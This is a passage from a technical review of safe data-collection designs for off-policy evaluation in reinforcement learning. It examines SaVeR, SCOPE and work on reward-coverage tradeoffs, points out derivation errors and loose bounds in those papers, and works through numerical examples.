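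√*n* ≥ (*g*/*α*) / (*cg*/*α* − 1), with *cg*/*α* greater than 1.

The derivation divides both sides by a negative number without reversing the inequality, so the printed condition admits the problems it should exclude. In the three-action example, the right-hand side is 10 / (8.9 − 1) = 1.27, so any test with two or more rounds counts as tractable. The printed formula also requires less data as the tolerance gets stricter, but according to the accompanying explanation it should require more.

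With the inequality in the correct direction, problems that meet the simple condition qualify at any size, and the others qualify only for a few rounds. The corrected condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes that every remaining episode runs the baseline, and a better action could leave more room within the limit. Still, the theorems that depend on tractability then cover a narrower class of problems, in which the informative policy either runs rarely or does little harm, and the limit barely affects accuracy.

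### Regret compared with what?

Mukherjee and colleagues define regret as SaVeR's mean squared error minus that of a "safe oracle", which knows the variance of every reward and cost signal but not the averages. Their conference poster notes that this differs from regret in conservative bandits, which is lost reward. They prove that this regret shrinks roughly as 1/*n*^1.5, faster than SaVeR's error itself, which shrinks as 1/*n*.

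The safe oracle is a weak standard because it follows the same three-way rule as SaVeR. In the three-action example, it would also take the unsafe action in only 10% of rounds. SaVeR can match it closely and still need 2.5 times as much data as the best safe policy. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula for the policy that minimises error within the limit.

The theorem also subtracts an upper bound on the oracle's error rather than the error itself. If the oracle's error were 1/*n*, the upper bound 3/*n* and SaVeR's error 2.9/*n*, the calculated regret would be negative, although SaVeR would need almost three times as many observations as the oracle to reach the same error.

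The upper bound is very loose. For a 15-state tree from the paper's experiments, the term that the bound adds for safety is many millions of times larger than the error of the unconstrained ideal. The theorem applies to that tree only after more than 70 million observations. It also relies on more exploration than the rule provides. By the formula in the appendix, the three-action example would need about 6,000 exploratory rounds out of 10,000, but the rule stops at 100.

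Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For target policies that choose evenly among the actions, no algorithm's regret can shrink faster than about 1/*n*^1.5 in every tractable problem. The bound contains a factor for the difficulty of staying safe, the square of

1 + gap / (tolerance × baseline's cost-value),

where the gap is the difference in cost-value between the oracle's policy and the baseline. With a gap of 0.4 and a baseline of 0.5, the factor is 81 at a 10% tolerance and 289 at 5%. It is not clear that the proof supports this factor. The theorem takes the larger of two terms, one with the factor and one without, but the last line of the proof takes the smaller, and then the factor drops out.

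Mukherjee and colleagues describe the upper and lower bounds as matching, but they note in an appendix that the two cannot be compared directly, because only the lower bound uses regret measured against the oracle's exact error. They conjecture that the lower bound also holds for their version of regret, and leave the proof to later work.

### Four experiments

The experiments compared SaVeR with the safe oracle and with "safe on-policy" sampling, which runs the target policy when the budget is positive and the baseline when the budget is negative. Both one-step experiments also included SEPEC, the method of Wan and colleagues.

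| Experiment | Size | SaVeR's error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated one-step choice | 2 steady actions, 10 noisy ones | Lower than safe on-policy and SEPEC |
| Film ratings from MovieLens | 30 films, 8,000 rounds | Lower than safe on-policy and SEPEC |
| Tree | 15 states, 2 actions in each | Lower than safe on-policy, eventually equal to the oracle |
| Grid | 16 cells, 4 moves in each | Lower than safe on-policy, equal to the oracle |

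Mukherjee and colleagues plot the results as curves and give no numerical values for the errors, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They report that every method stayed within the limit. In the two one-step experiments and on the grid, SaVeR's budget stayed close to zero, while safe on-policy sampling (and SEPEC, where it was included) built up a large unused surplus. On the tree, SaVeR, the oracle and safe on-policy sampling had almost equal budgets.

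In the simulated one-step problem, two steady actions have average rewards of 0.5 (the baseline) and 0.9, with a variance of 0.0001. The other actions are noisy, with average rewards between 0.02 and 0.03 and a variance of 40. The cost signal has the same averages as the reward. The target policy takes each steady action 40% of the time and splits the remaining 20% among the noisy ones. For the best accuracy, however, the noisy actions should get about 99% of the rounds.

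The target policy is already safe in this problem, with a cost-value of about 0.565, which is higher than the baseline's. Safe on-policy sampling therefore never has to run the baseline, and it gives the noisy actions 20% of the rounds. SaVeR can do better only by giving those actions more rounds. With a 25% tolerance, as in the tree and grid experiments, the three-way rule would give them 26%. With a 10% tolerance it would give them 11%, and running the target policy would be safer and more accurate than following the rule.

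Mukherjee and colleagues attribute SaVeR's success to taking the action worth 0.9 often enough to offset the unsafe ones, but the published rule does not do this. Once the variances are known, the accuracy rule gives that action about 0.3% of its rounds, and only the baseline rebuilds the budget.

In the comparison with SEPEC, the two methods also differ in several ways. SEPEC fixes its policy before collecting data and uses importance weights, while SaVeR adapts its policy and averages the rewards for each action. SEPEC treats the average squared reward as equal across actions, but in this simulation that average is about 40 for the noisy actions and 0.25 for the baseline. An adaptive method that learns the variances has a large advantage here, however it handles safety.

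The MovieLens experiment drew on a collection of a million real ratings of about 4,000 films by 6,000 people. The researchers simplified the ratings of 128 users so that each user preferred one of four films, and then chose 30 films as the actions. They invented the cost signal, giving the noisier films "high-cost means" and calling these films unsafe. But in their formulation a high cost-value is good, so they presumably used "cost" in its everyday sense here. The descriptions of the tree and the grid contain the same ambiguity.

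The experiment used the same tree as the 2022 tests of ReVar, with a cost signal added. SaVeR and safe on-policy sampling returned to the baseline policy about equally often, so SaVeR's lower error came from choosing better actions in the remaining episodes. This is the clearest evidence for the method, because both algorithms followed the same safety rule and differed only in the policy they ran when the budget allowed them to leave the baseline.

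On the grid, the target policy moves right or down 90% of the time, towards the finish in the opposite corner. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the left and up moves as noisy but list a reward variance of 0.01 for all four moves, which must be a misprint. In both the tree and the grid, the algorithm could look up the baseline's exact cost-value whenever its budget was negative.

### How often the limit fails

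Mukherjee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of episodes in which the calculated budget is negative. They do not prove that the total stays above the minimum after every episode. The bound's main term grows in proportion to *n*. In the three-action example, that term is 4.4 times the total number of rounds, so the bound would hold even if the budget were negative in every round.

A tighter proof would not remove the proportional growth, because SaVeR runs the baseline only when the budget is negative. If the informative policy has a value below the minimum, SaVeR must keep returning to the baseline, so a fixed share of the episodes must begin with a negative budget. In the example, each unsafe round lowers the budget by 0.45 and nine baseline rounds restore it, so the budget is negative after about nine rounds in ten.

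A second theorem shows that the difference between SaVeR's bound and the safe oracle's shrinks as data accumulate. This result is not very reassuring, because the oracle's bound grows as fast as SaVeR's.

How serious this is depends on the confidence margins. With large margins, the true total can be well above the minimum even when the calculated budget is negative. Without margins, the firm would breach its limit most of the time, but only slightly. Cost-values cannot be negative and SaVeR returns to the baseline as soon as the budget is negative, so the total shortfall never exceeds the minimum for one episode. After 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.45 out of a required 4,500, or 0.01%, which would be hard to see on a plot.

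A shortfall of that size hardly matters if the loss is in sales. It matters more if one bad episode means a damaged machine, but a limit on the running total is the wrong constraint for that case.

### Several routes to the same state

The accuracy rule and the regret theorems are exact only for trees. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a significant limitation of ReVar, and SaVeR shares it. Trees suit some problems, such as games in which the moves so far can identify the position. Games are the main application in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026).

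An analyst can turn any problem with a fixed number of steps into a tree by treating each history as a separate state. With two actions and deterministic outcomes, ten steps produce 1,023 states and 20 steps produce more than a million. The analyst also has to average the rewards separately for each history, even when two histories lead to the same situation, so each average uses fewer observations.

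On the grid, Mukherjee and colleagues instead kept the 16 cells and ignored the extra routes, as they had with ReVar. The "oracle" that SaVeR matched there used the same approximation. Neither the experiment nor the theorems show how far SaVeR and this oracle were from the most accurate safe policy for the grid.

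## Limits at every state relative to the target policy, 2024 to 2025

Unlike SaVeR, SCOPE (Safety-Constrained Optimal Policy Evaluation) does not allow a firm to build up a surplus over many episodes and use it on a high-cost one. Chen and colleagues released SCOPE in October 2024, four months after SaVeR, and presented it at ICLR in 2025. At every step and in every state, the behaviour policy's expected cost from then on may exceed the target policy's by no more than the tolerance. SCOPE fixes the behaviour policy before collection starts and does not require known transition probabilities.

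### One decision

For a single decision, let *p*(*a*) and *b*(*a*) again be the probabilities of action *a* under the target and behaviour policies, and *r*(*a*) and *c*(*a*) its reward and cost. SCOPE solves the problem

minimise Σ *p*(*a*)² × *r*(*a*)² / *b*(*a*)

subject to Σ *b*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1 + tolerance) × Σ *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The first line is the part of the variance that depends on the behaviour policy. It is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and the limit is linear in the probabilities. A standard solver can therefore find the best policy.

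The target policy always meets the limit, because the tolerance cannot be negative and the limit is therefore never below the target policy's own expected cost. The solver picks the policy with the lowest variance from a set that includes the target policy, so the result is never less accurate than on-policy evaluation. The estimate is also unbiased, because SCOPE considers only policies that keep coverage.

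Suppose a data centre has three cooling settings that save 1, 3 and 4 units of energy per hour. Only the third strains the pumps, at a cost of 1 per hour. The target policy uses the settings 40%, 40% and 20% of the time.

| Behaviour policy | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Cost per hour | Variance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| Most accurate | 17% | 50% | 33% | 0.33 | 0 |
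| SCOPE, zero tolerance | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| SCOPE, 25% tolerance | 19% | 56% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

With zero tolerance, the third setting cannot exceed its 20% share. SCOPE follows the one-step rule and divides the other 80% between the harmless settings in the ratio 1 to 3, which cuts the variance by more than half without increasing the safety cost.

With only two actions, SCOPE may be unable to reduce variance without adding risk. In the earlier data-centre example, the target policy used the experimental setting 5% of the time, and the policy that gave the most accurate estimates used it 27% of the time. Only that setting overheated the servers, so SCOPE with zero tolerance would run the target policy. A tolerance of 100% would allow the experimental setting 10% of the time, which would cut the variance from 5.95 to 3.53 but double the rate of overheating.

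### Several decisions

Ideally, the designer would minimise the variance of the estimate from a whole episode while limiting the total expected cost. Chen and colleagues call this problem very challenging to solve directly, because each action affects what happens later. They instead work backwards from the last step, as ReVar does in a tree.

At the last step, every state is a one-step problem. At an earlier step, the cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the expected cost of the remaining steps under the behaviour policy already chosen for them. Chen and colleagues also replace the squared reward at these steps with what they call the *extended reward*.

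The extended reward is the average square of everything the estimate will add up from this step on, before applying the current step's importance weight. Let *r* be the reward now and *q* the total that the target policy would expect from now on. The formula is the one from the offline-data design of Liu and colleagues, with a ratio added:

extended reward now = 2*qr* − *r*² + the average of (*p*′ / *b*′) × extended reward next.

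The average is over the possible next states and the actions the target policy would take there. *p*′ and *b*′ are the two policies' probabilities of those actions. The offline-data design needs no ratio because it assumes the target policy will make the later decisions, whereas SCOPE has already chosen the later behaviour policy.

If costs are never negative, the behaviour policy can always use the target policy's action probabilities at the current step without exceeding the limit. Suppose the tolerance is 10%, and from some state the target policy has an expected cost of 2 now and 8 later, so the limit is 11. Under the behaviour policy, the later steps may have an expected cost of at most 8.8. If it copies the target policy at the current step, the expected total is at most 10.8.

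### Why the state-by-state limit is stricter

If the limit holds in every starting state, it also holds for the average over starting states, which is the cost-value, but the reverse is not true. Suppose half of a shop's visitors are new and half are returning, and the target policy makes 2% of new visitors and 8% of returning visitors unsubscribe. A behaviour policy that makes 5% of each group unsubscribe has the same cost-value, but two and a half times as many new visitors unsubscribe. A limit on the cost-value would allow this policy, but SCOPE with zero tolerance would not.

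There is evidence from language models that such trade-offs happen in practice. Peng, Guo and colleagues call them "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, and anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes a limit on average harm even though one answer is unsafe. They also took a model that already met such a limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and trained it further. Training under the average limit did not make it safer, but penalising each unsafe answer did.

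If each prompt is a state, a safe answer to one prompt would not offset an unsafe answer to another under SCOPE, but SCOPE would still average the costs of the different answers the model might give to the same prompt. Its limit also applies to the total cost from a state onward, so if the target policy has a cost of 1 in each of ten steps, the behaviour policy may have a cost of 10 in the first step and none afterwards. Wachi and colleagues list stricter formulations that would rule this out by limiting each step's expected cost, or by guaranteeing that each step's actual cost stays within a limit.

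In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) had already used local, linear constraints to guarantee the overall safety of a behaviour policy during training. They aimed to learn a better policy, whereas SCOPE applies local limits to evaluation.

### In what sense the policy is optimal

The behaviour policy that Chen and colleagues call optimal may not be the most accurate policy that meets the limits. Suppose a robot makes two decisions. It first pushes a crate either gently (reward 1, cost 0) or hard (reward 9, cost 1). It then lets go in one of two ways, both with a reward of 1 but with costs of 0 and 1. The target policy chooses each option with probability 0.5, so its expected cost is 1 at the start and 0.5 at the second decision.

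With zero tolerance, SCOPE begins with the second decision. The two rewards are equal, so an even split gives the lowest variance there, and its cost of 0.5 just meets the limit. That leaves 0.5 for the first decision, so the robot may push hard at most half the time. SCOPE returns the target policy itself, with a variance of 16.

Now suppose the robot pushes hard 70% of the time and chooses the costly way of letting go 30% of the time. The expected cost is 1 at the start and 0.3 at the second decision, so this policy also meets both limits, and its variance is only 3.3. SCOPE does not find this policy because it minimises the variance at the second decision regardless of how much cost that leaves for the first.

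For whole episodes, the theorems show only that, with exact quantities, the variance is no higher than with on-policy evaluation and the expected total cost is within the tolerance. Both results hold in this example.

### Learning the policy from old logs

Each record in the log needs the step number, the state, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state. As in the design of Liu and colleagues, the records do not have to form whole episodes, and the policies that produced them can be unknown.

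The algorithm first uses the log to estimate the expected total reward and total cost of following the target policy after each action. It does this with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a neural network on the last step, uses its predictions as part of the training data for the step before, and continues back to the first step. The algorithm then works backward from the last step again, estimating the extended rewards and solving the one-step problem at each step. The firm runs the resulting behaviour policy and computes the estimate with per-decision importance weighting.

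The exact theorems no longer guarantee safety here, because both sides of the cost limit are estimates. In the earlier data centre example, the experimental setting overheats the servers in 2% of hours. If the log contains 40 hours on that setting, it has a 45% chance of recording no overheating. The estimated cost is then zero for every policy, so every policy appears to meet the limit. An otherwise accurate SCOPE would then use the setting 27% of the time and overheat the servers more than five times as often as the target policy.

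Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy may be inaccurate when there is too little data. They recommend on-policy evaluation as a safe backup, but it is only as safe as the target policy. Their example of too little data is a single record, and they give no rule for deciding how much is enough.

The printed algorithm is incomplete for tolerances above zero. The limit depends on the behaviour policy's expected future cost, but the listed steps estimate only the target policy's. Using the target policy's estimate for both can let an episode exceed its limit. Suppose the target policy has a cost of 1 in each of ten steps and the tolerance is 10%, so the whole episode should cost at most 11. The first step may then cost 2, because 2 + 9 = 11. The second may cost 1.9, because 1.9 + 8 = 9.9, which is the limit for the nine remaining steps. If every step uses its full allowance,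 the episode costs 15.5. With zero tolerance, the substitution is harmless, and Chen and colleagues used zero tolerance in their experiments.

The formulas also treat the reward of an action in a given state as a fixed number, which causes a problem when rewards are random. An action's extended reward should increase by the variance of its current reward, but averaging 2*qr* − *r*² over the logged rewards reduces it by that variance instead. For steps before the last, the behaviour policy would then take actions with noisy rewards too rarely, when under Neyman's rule it should take them more often.

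### The cost of unconstrained collection

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on two kinds of simulated task and compared it with on-policy evaluation, robust on-policy sampling and the unconstrained offline-data design. In each environment, they evaluated 30 target policies 30 times each, for 900 runs per method. All methods used the same log of 1,000 episodes from 30 policies of varying quality.

In the first task, Gridworld, a simulated agent moves around a square grid for a fixed number of steps. Each move succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the agent moves at random. The smaller version has a 10 × 10 grid and ten steps, which gives 1,000 combinations of position and time. The larger version has 27,000 combinations.

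The second task used five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a four-legged "ant", a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and two pole-balancing machines. Each episode lasted 100 steps. The cost depended on the size of the forces the robot applied, because large forces can cause sudden movements.

In the table, on-policy evaluation has a variance of 1 and a cost per episode of 1. The last two columns give the total cost of matching the accuracy that on-policy evaluation reaches at a total cost of 1,000.

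| Task | Variance: SCOPE | Variance: offline-data design | Cost per episode: SCOPE | Cost per episode: offline-data design | Total cost: SCOPE | Total cost: offline-data design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1,000 states | 0.547 | 0.460 | 0.861 | 1.602 | 472 | 738 |
| Grid, 27,000 states | 0.575 | 0.484 | 0.849 | 1.590 | 487 | 765 |
| Ant | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 1.397 | 746 | 1,136 |
| Hopper | 0.596 | 0.542 | 0.930 | 1.523 | 552 | 824 |
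| Double pendulum | 0.778 | 0.724 | 0.876 | 1.399 | 681 | 1,014 |
| Single pendulum | 0.439 | 0.351 | 0.961 | 1.743 | 425 | 615 |
| Walker | 0.728 | 0.696 | 0.953 | 1.485 | 694 | 1,031 |

The unconstrained design was the most accurate per episode in every environment, but each episode cost 40% to 74% more than an on-policy one. Because it needs fewer episodes for a given accuracy, its total cost was still lower than that of on-policy evaluation on the grids, the hopper and the single pendulum. On the other three robots, its total cost was slightly higher.

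SCOPE gave up a little accuracy and had a lower cost per episode than on-policy evaluation in all seven environments. At equal accuracy, its total cost was 51% to 53% lower on the grids and 25.4% to 57.5% lower on the robots, mostly because it needed fewer episodes. For the single pendulum, which had the largest reduction in total cost, an episode cost only 4% less than an on-policy one.

With zero tolerance, the behaviour policy's cost can still be lower than the target policy's. In some states the informative actions have low cost, and SCOPE's cost falls below the limit. The exact method keeps it within the limit in every other state, so the average cost is lower.

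Robust on-policy sampling had a cost per episode 7% to 8% higher than on-policy evaluation on the grids, and between 1% lower and 6% higher on the robots. Its costs should be similar to those of on-policy evaluation, because it keeps the data close to the target policy's proportions. Chen and colleagues describe its costs as "much larger", which fits the unconstrained design but not these figures. The method reduced the variance by 1% to 5% on the grids, much less than SCOPE did.

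The paper's main text gives total costs on the grids of 425 for SCOPE and 880 for the unconstrained design, but the appendix gives the figures in the table. The 425 appears to be misplaced, since it matches the result for the single pendulum. Multiplying the reported variances by the costs per episode gives almost the same totals as the appendix. By the appendix figures, SCOPE's total cost was 31% to 36% lower than the unconstrained design's, not 50% lower as the main text states.

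These results may not carry over to other problems. Chen and colleagues generated the grids' rewards and costs at random. If the costs had been unrelated to both the rewards and the target policies, informative actions would have had no higher costs than others, and the unconstrained design would have had about the same cost as on-policy evaluation. The figure of 1.6 suggests that either informative actions had higher costs in these grids or the target policies favoured low-cost actions, but neither is in the description.

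On the robots, the behaviour policy controlled only the first component of each action, which Chen and colleagues divided into discrete choices. A trained policy controlled the rest. The ant has eight motors, so SCOPE set the force of only one of them in that test.

The published costs are also averages over whole episodes and 30 target policies, so they do not show whether the limit held for each target policy or in each state. The 900 runs apparently shared one log per environment, so they do not show how often an unlucky log would lead to an unsafe behaviour policy.

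*Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, the conference version of the paper, describes SCOPE in its abstract as the only existing method to achieve both substantial variance reduction and constraint satisfaction. The experiments support this only for the methods they compared. SaVeR, which had already been published with the same two aims, was not among them. A direct comparison would be awkward because the two methods limit different things. In the three-action example from the previous section, the target policy breaks SaVeR's limit but meets SCOPE's by definition.

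### The argument over fixed thresholds

Safe learning algorithms usually keep the cost-value below a fixed threshold. Chen and colleagues object that this requires extra work to ensure that at least one policy can meet the threshold. A limit relative to the target policy avoids that work. They also consider the target policy the natural reference because they aim to do better than on-policy evaluation. Users can adjust the tolerance to suit their problem.

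The objection is strongest for limits that apply in every state. Suppose a robot has slipped and has at least a 30% chance of falling whatever it does next. No policy can then meet a limit of 5% in every state. SCOPE requires only that the robot be no more likely to fall than under the target policy. A fixed limit on the total cost from the start is easier to meet, since the robot may rarely slip. A firm with a known safe policy can also check that at least one policy meets that limit.

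As evidence of the difficulty, Chen and colleagues cite *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), whose algorithm improves a policy under a fixed cost limit. A bad step can produce a policy that breaks the limit, and the algorithm may then need a recovery step that only reduces the cost. But approximation error causes these violations, and a relative limit does not remove it. SCOPE's learned policy can also break its limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* guards against such errors by limiting an upper bound on the cost instead of the cost itself, which gives it a margin that SCOPE's algorithm lacks.

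### When the target policy is unsafe

A firm often evaluates a policy because it does not yet know whether the policy is safe. In the case Mukherjee and colleagues consider, the target policy comes from old data and has never run in a real application, so they take the policy already in use as the reference. SCOPE's theorem would hold even if the target policy overheated the servers every hour, and with a tolerance of zero the behaviour policy could do the same.

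In the shop's mailing-list example, the target policy loses 50 subscribers per 1,000 visitors and the baseline policy loses 10. With zero tolerance, SCOPE permits a loss of 50. The shop's managers wanted to lose no more than 20, so they would reject the behaviour policy that counts as safe under SCOPE.

Users could add their own linear limit to SCOPE's. The problem would stay convex, but the target policy would no longer satisfy every limit, so the estimate would no longer be guaranteed to be at least as accurate as on-policy evaluation. To lose no more than 20 subscribers per 1,000 visitors, the shop can show the coupon to at most 20% of visitors. The variance per visitor is then 0.89 instead of 0.20, so the test needs about 4,400 visitors to match the accuracy of 1,000 on-policy visitors. Compared with free delivery for everyone, it loses about 44 extra subscribers, slightly more than the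 40 lost in the shorter on-policy test. The stricter limit therefore does not reduce the total harm if the test runs to the end, but it slows the harm enough for the shop to notice and stop the test.

The baseline policy is a better reference when it is already accepted, its expected harm is known, and nobody has established that the target policy is safe. The target policy is a reasonable reference when the firm would otherwise run it, for example in a final trial after safety checks. If SCOPE's estimates are accurate and the tolerance is zero, it cannot increase the expected harm per episode compared with running the target policy. When a firm wants a more precise estimate for the policy it already uses, the target and baseline are the same.

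Sometimes there is no baseline. A new kind of robot may have no predecessor, or the old control policy may not work on the new machine. A firm may also have used a policy for years without recording the harm it did. The limit must then be either fixed, which someone has to justify, or set relative to the target policy, which someone first has to test for safety in another way.

### Work since SCOPE

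Later research has further developed the part of the method that improves accuracy. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts the one-step-optimal policy of Liu and colleagues to problems that discount later rewards, and uses it both to evaluate policies and to learn better ones. More informative data can also help with learning, because high-variance estimates make policy updates noisy and training less stable.

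Chen, Luo and colleagues, whose team includes all three SCOPE authors, returned to evaluation in August 2026 with their variance-only design for inaccurate simulators. They left the design of Liu and colleagues out of their experiments because it computes its behaviour policy from logs and cannot adapt if the transition probabilities change at deployment. SCOPE also learns from logs. If a pump has worn out since the log was recorded, SCOPE's cost and reward estimates are out of date, and a behaviour policy that meets the limit under those estimates may exceed it in operation.

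## When accurate data collection also earns more reward, 2026

SaVeR and SCOPE limit harm because the most informative actions can also be the most harmful, but accuracy does not always conflict with reward. In May 2026, Douglas and colleagues proved that for single decisions with yes-or-no rewards, the logging policy that gives the most accurate importance-weighted estimate earns, on average, at least as much as the target policy. They conclude that a firm with one known target policy should collect data with this logging policy instead of running the target policy in a live test.

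### Why accuracy favours rewarding actions

For yes-or-no rewards, the general variance-minimising rule reduces to

*b*(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*) × √*μ*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the target policy's probability and *μ*(*a*) the chance of a reward. A visitor who buys nothing adds zero to the estimate, whatever the weight. The large jumps come from sales with large weights. Showing an action more often reduces its weight, which helps most if the action sells often.

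Let *h*(*a*) be anything that depends on the action, such as its reward or its harm. Switching from the target policy to the best logging policy changes the average of *h* by

(covariance of √*μ* and *h*) / (average of √*μ*),

with both terms computed over the target policy's actions. The covariance is positive if √*μ* and *h* tend to be high for the same actions. When *h* is the chance of a reward, the two always rise together, so the change cannot be negative. It is zero if the target policy always takes the same action, because the best logging policy is then the target policy itself. In the shop, the best logging policy shows the coupon to 83% of visitors instead of 80%, which raises sales from 280 to 283 per 1,000 visitors.

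### Reward against coverage

The logging policy must also record the target policy's actions often enough, even if they rarely earn a reward. Douglas and colleagues call this the *reward–coverage tradeoff*. In their example, a platform recommends one of two programmes. Viewers stream the first 90% of the time and the second 10%.

| Target policy's share for the first programme | Best logging policy's share | Streams per viewer, target policy | Streams per viewer, logging policy |
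|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.18 | 0.30 |

In both cases, the variance per viewer falls from 0.148 under on-policy evaluation to 0.112.

With many actions and few records, leaving an action out can reduce the error, because the bias may be smaller than the variance it removes. Douglas and colleagues prove that including an action is better than leaving it out if its logging probability exceeds

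1 / (*μ*(*a*) × (*n* + 1)),

where *n* is the expected number of records for that kind of visitor. With 1,000 records and a 10% chance of a reward, the threshold is about 1%. The proof keeps all the other probabilities fixed, so strictly it applies only if the extra probability comes from actions that the target policy never takes.

The main results require coverage because minimising error alone can lead to a useless design. A log that contains none of the target policy's actions always gives an estimate of zero, which has no variance but contains no information about the policy.

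### Unknown rewards and unknown targets

A platform that knew the exact probability of every reward could calculate the target policy's value without collecting any data. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and a real design has to estimate these probabilities or work without them.

If the designer knows the target policy but nothing about the rewards, running the target policy itself gives the smallest worst-case error. The designer then gets neither the extra accuracy nor the extra reward.

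If the designer knows the rewards but not the target policy, the best worst-case design is

*b*(*a*) = *μ*(*a*) / (*c* + *μ*(*a*)²),

with *c* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the two programmes, *c* is 0.39 and the shares are 75% and 25%. The variance per viewer is then at most 0.39 for any target policy, compared with up to 0.99 for an even split. The design also earns 0.70 streams per viewer instead of 0.50.

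A firm may instead have several candidate policies. To minimise their average error, the designer squares each action's probability under every candidate, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result replaces the target probability in the rule. Suppose one candidate splits its recommendations evenly between items A and B, and the other splits them evenly between A and C. If all three items are equally popular, A gets 41% of the traffic and B and C get 29% each. Averaging the two candidates' probabilities would give 50%, 25% and 25%.

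Wrong reward estimates can reverse both benefits. Suppose the target policy shows the first programme to 10% of viewers, and the platform swaps its estimates of the two streaming rates. Under the rule, the platform then shows the first programme to 3.6% of viewers and earns 0.13 streams per viewer instead of the target policy's 0.18. The variance of its estimate is twice that of on-policy evaluation.

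Douglas and colleagues reduce this risk by moving each estimate towards the average for that kind of visitor. The weight on the average is

noise variance / (noise variance + true variance between actions).

If both variances are equal, an estimate of 50% moves halfway to an average of 20%, to 35%. If the estimates are pure noise, they all become equal and the rule returns the target policy. The firm can calculate the weight from old records it did not use to fit the reward model.

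They tested this adjustment with 1,000 kinds of user, 1,000 items and 50,000 records. At every noise level, the adjusted design had a lower error and earned more reward than the target policy. But the simulated estimates varied randomly around the true rates. The adjustment would not correct a systematic mistake, such as one caused by estimating the rates from a holiday week.

### Policies with a single setting

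Some systems cannot serve a separately calculated probability for every user and item. Douglas and colleagues suggest three simpler kinds of logging policy, each with one setting that ranges from always choosing the best-looking item to choosing evenly among all items:

- *Top-k* chooses evenly among the *k* items with the highest estimated rewards.
- *Power-normalised* makes each probability proportional to the estimated reward raised to a chosen power.
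- *Softmax* makes each probability proportional to an exponential function of the estimated reward.

The simulation had a catalogue of 100,000 items and a target policy that chose evenly among the best 200. This policy's true value was about 0.043. The table gives the typical error with 1,000 records and the best setting for each kind of policy.

| Logging policy | Best setting | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
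| Top-*k* | 181 items | 0.0063 |
| Power-normalised | Power of 0.91 | 0.0071 |
| Softmax | Factor of 71 | 0.044 |

On-policy evaluation would have a typical error of about 0.0064, which a well-chosen top-*k* policy roughly matches. Softmax sends too much traffic to the tens of thousands of items that the target policy never shows, and its typical error is as large as the value being estimated.

The top-*k* and power-normalised policies also did best in a second run with more data, where they were almost equally accurate. The main text gives the size of this run as 100,000 records, but the reported errors are too small for that and would be consistent with about a million.

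For top-*k*, Douglas and colleagues recommend starting with the number of items that the target policy uses. If the target policy is unknown, they advise choosing items more evenly, because the bias from missing items does not shrink as the log grows.

### Other estimators and other rewards

The pull towards reward comes partly from plain importance weighting. A *doubly robust* estimator first predicts the reward, applies the weight only to the prediction error, and then adds back the prediction for the target policy. If the predictions are correct, only the noise in the rewards matters, and the best logging policy for a yes-or-no reward is

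*b*(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*) × √(*μ*(*a*) × (1 − *μ*(*a*))).

Outcomes with a 90% chance and a 10% chance have the same variance, so the best policy for collecting data in the streaming example is the target policy. It earns 0.18 streams per viewer, compared with 0.30 for the best logging policy under plain weighting, but its variance is lower, at 0.09.

The most accurate logging policy can even choose the worse action more often. If the two programmes have streaming rates of 90% and 50% and the target policy splits viewers evenly between them, the most accurate logging policy shows the better programme to only 37.5% of viewers. It earns 0.65 streams per viewer, compared with the target policy's 0.70.

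Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, had already designed the behaviour policy and the subtracted prediction together for multi-step problems. Their formula uses the expected reward only in the squared difference between it and the prediction, so a high expected reward doesn't increase data collection if the prediction is accurate. Douglas and colleagues leave estimators of this kind to future work.

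They also leave out rewards other than 0 and 1, for which the theorem can fail even with plain weighting. In the earlier example, one action gives a steady reward of 1 and the other gives an erratic reward that averages 0.1. The most accurate policy takes the erratic action 91% of the time and earns 0.18 per decision, while the target policy earns 0.55.

### Better than the target policy, worse than production

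Even where the theorem holds, it compares the logging policy only with the target policy. Suppose the platform's production policy always recommends the first programme and earns 0.90 streams per viewer, while the target policy recommends it 10% of the time and earns 0.18. The most accurate logging policy earns 0.30, which is more than the target policy earns but only a third of what the production policy earns. A minimum reward set relative to the production policy's, as in *Safe Optimal Design with Applications in Off-Policy Learning* (2022), would rule out this logging policy.

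The last two columns of the table show how many viewers each policy needs to match the accuracy of 1,000 on-policy viewers and how many streams the platform loses in that time compared with production.

| Logging policy | Share for the first programme | Streams per viewer | Viewers needed | Streams lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 10% | 0.18 | 1,000 | 720 |
| Most accurate | 25% | 0.30 | 756 | 454 |
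| Most accurate within a 10% tolerance | 89% | 0.81 | about 4,730 | 425 |

Like the shop's stricter limit on unsubscribes, the constraint hardly changes the total loss but spreads it over a longer test. The test here is about six times as long as with the most accurate policy.

If the target policy is already known to meet a limit on lost reward, the theorem implies that the best logging policy meets it too, so a separate limit is unnecessary. But the firm usually runs the test because it does not know the target policy's value.

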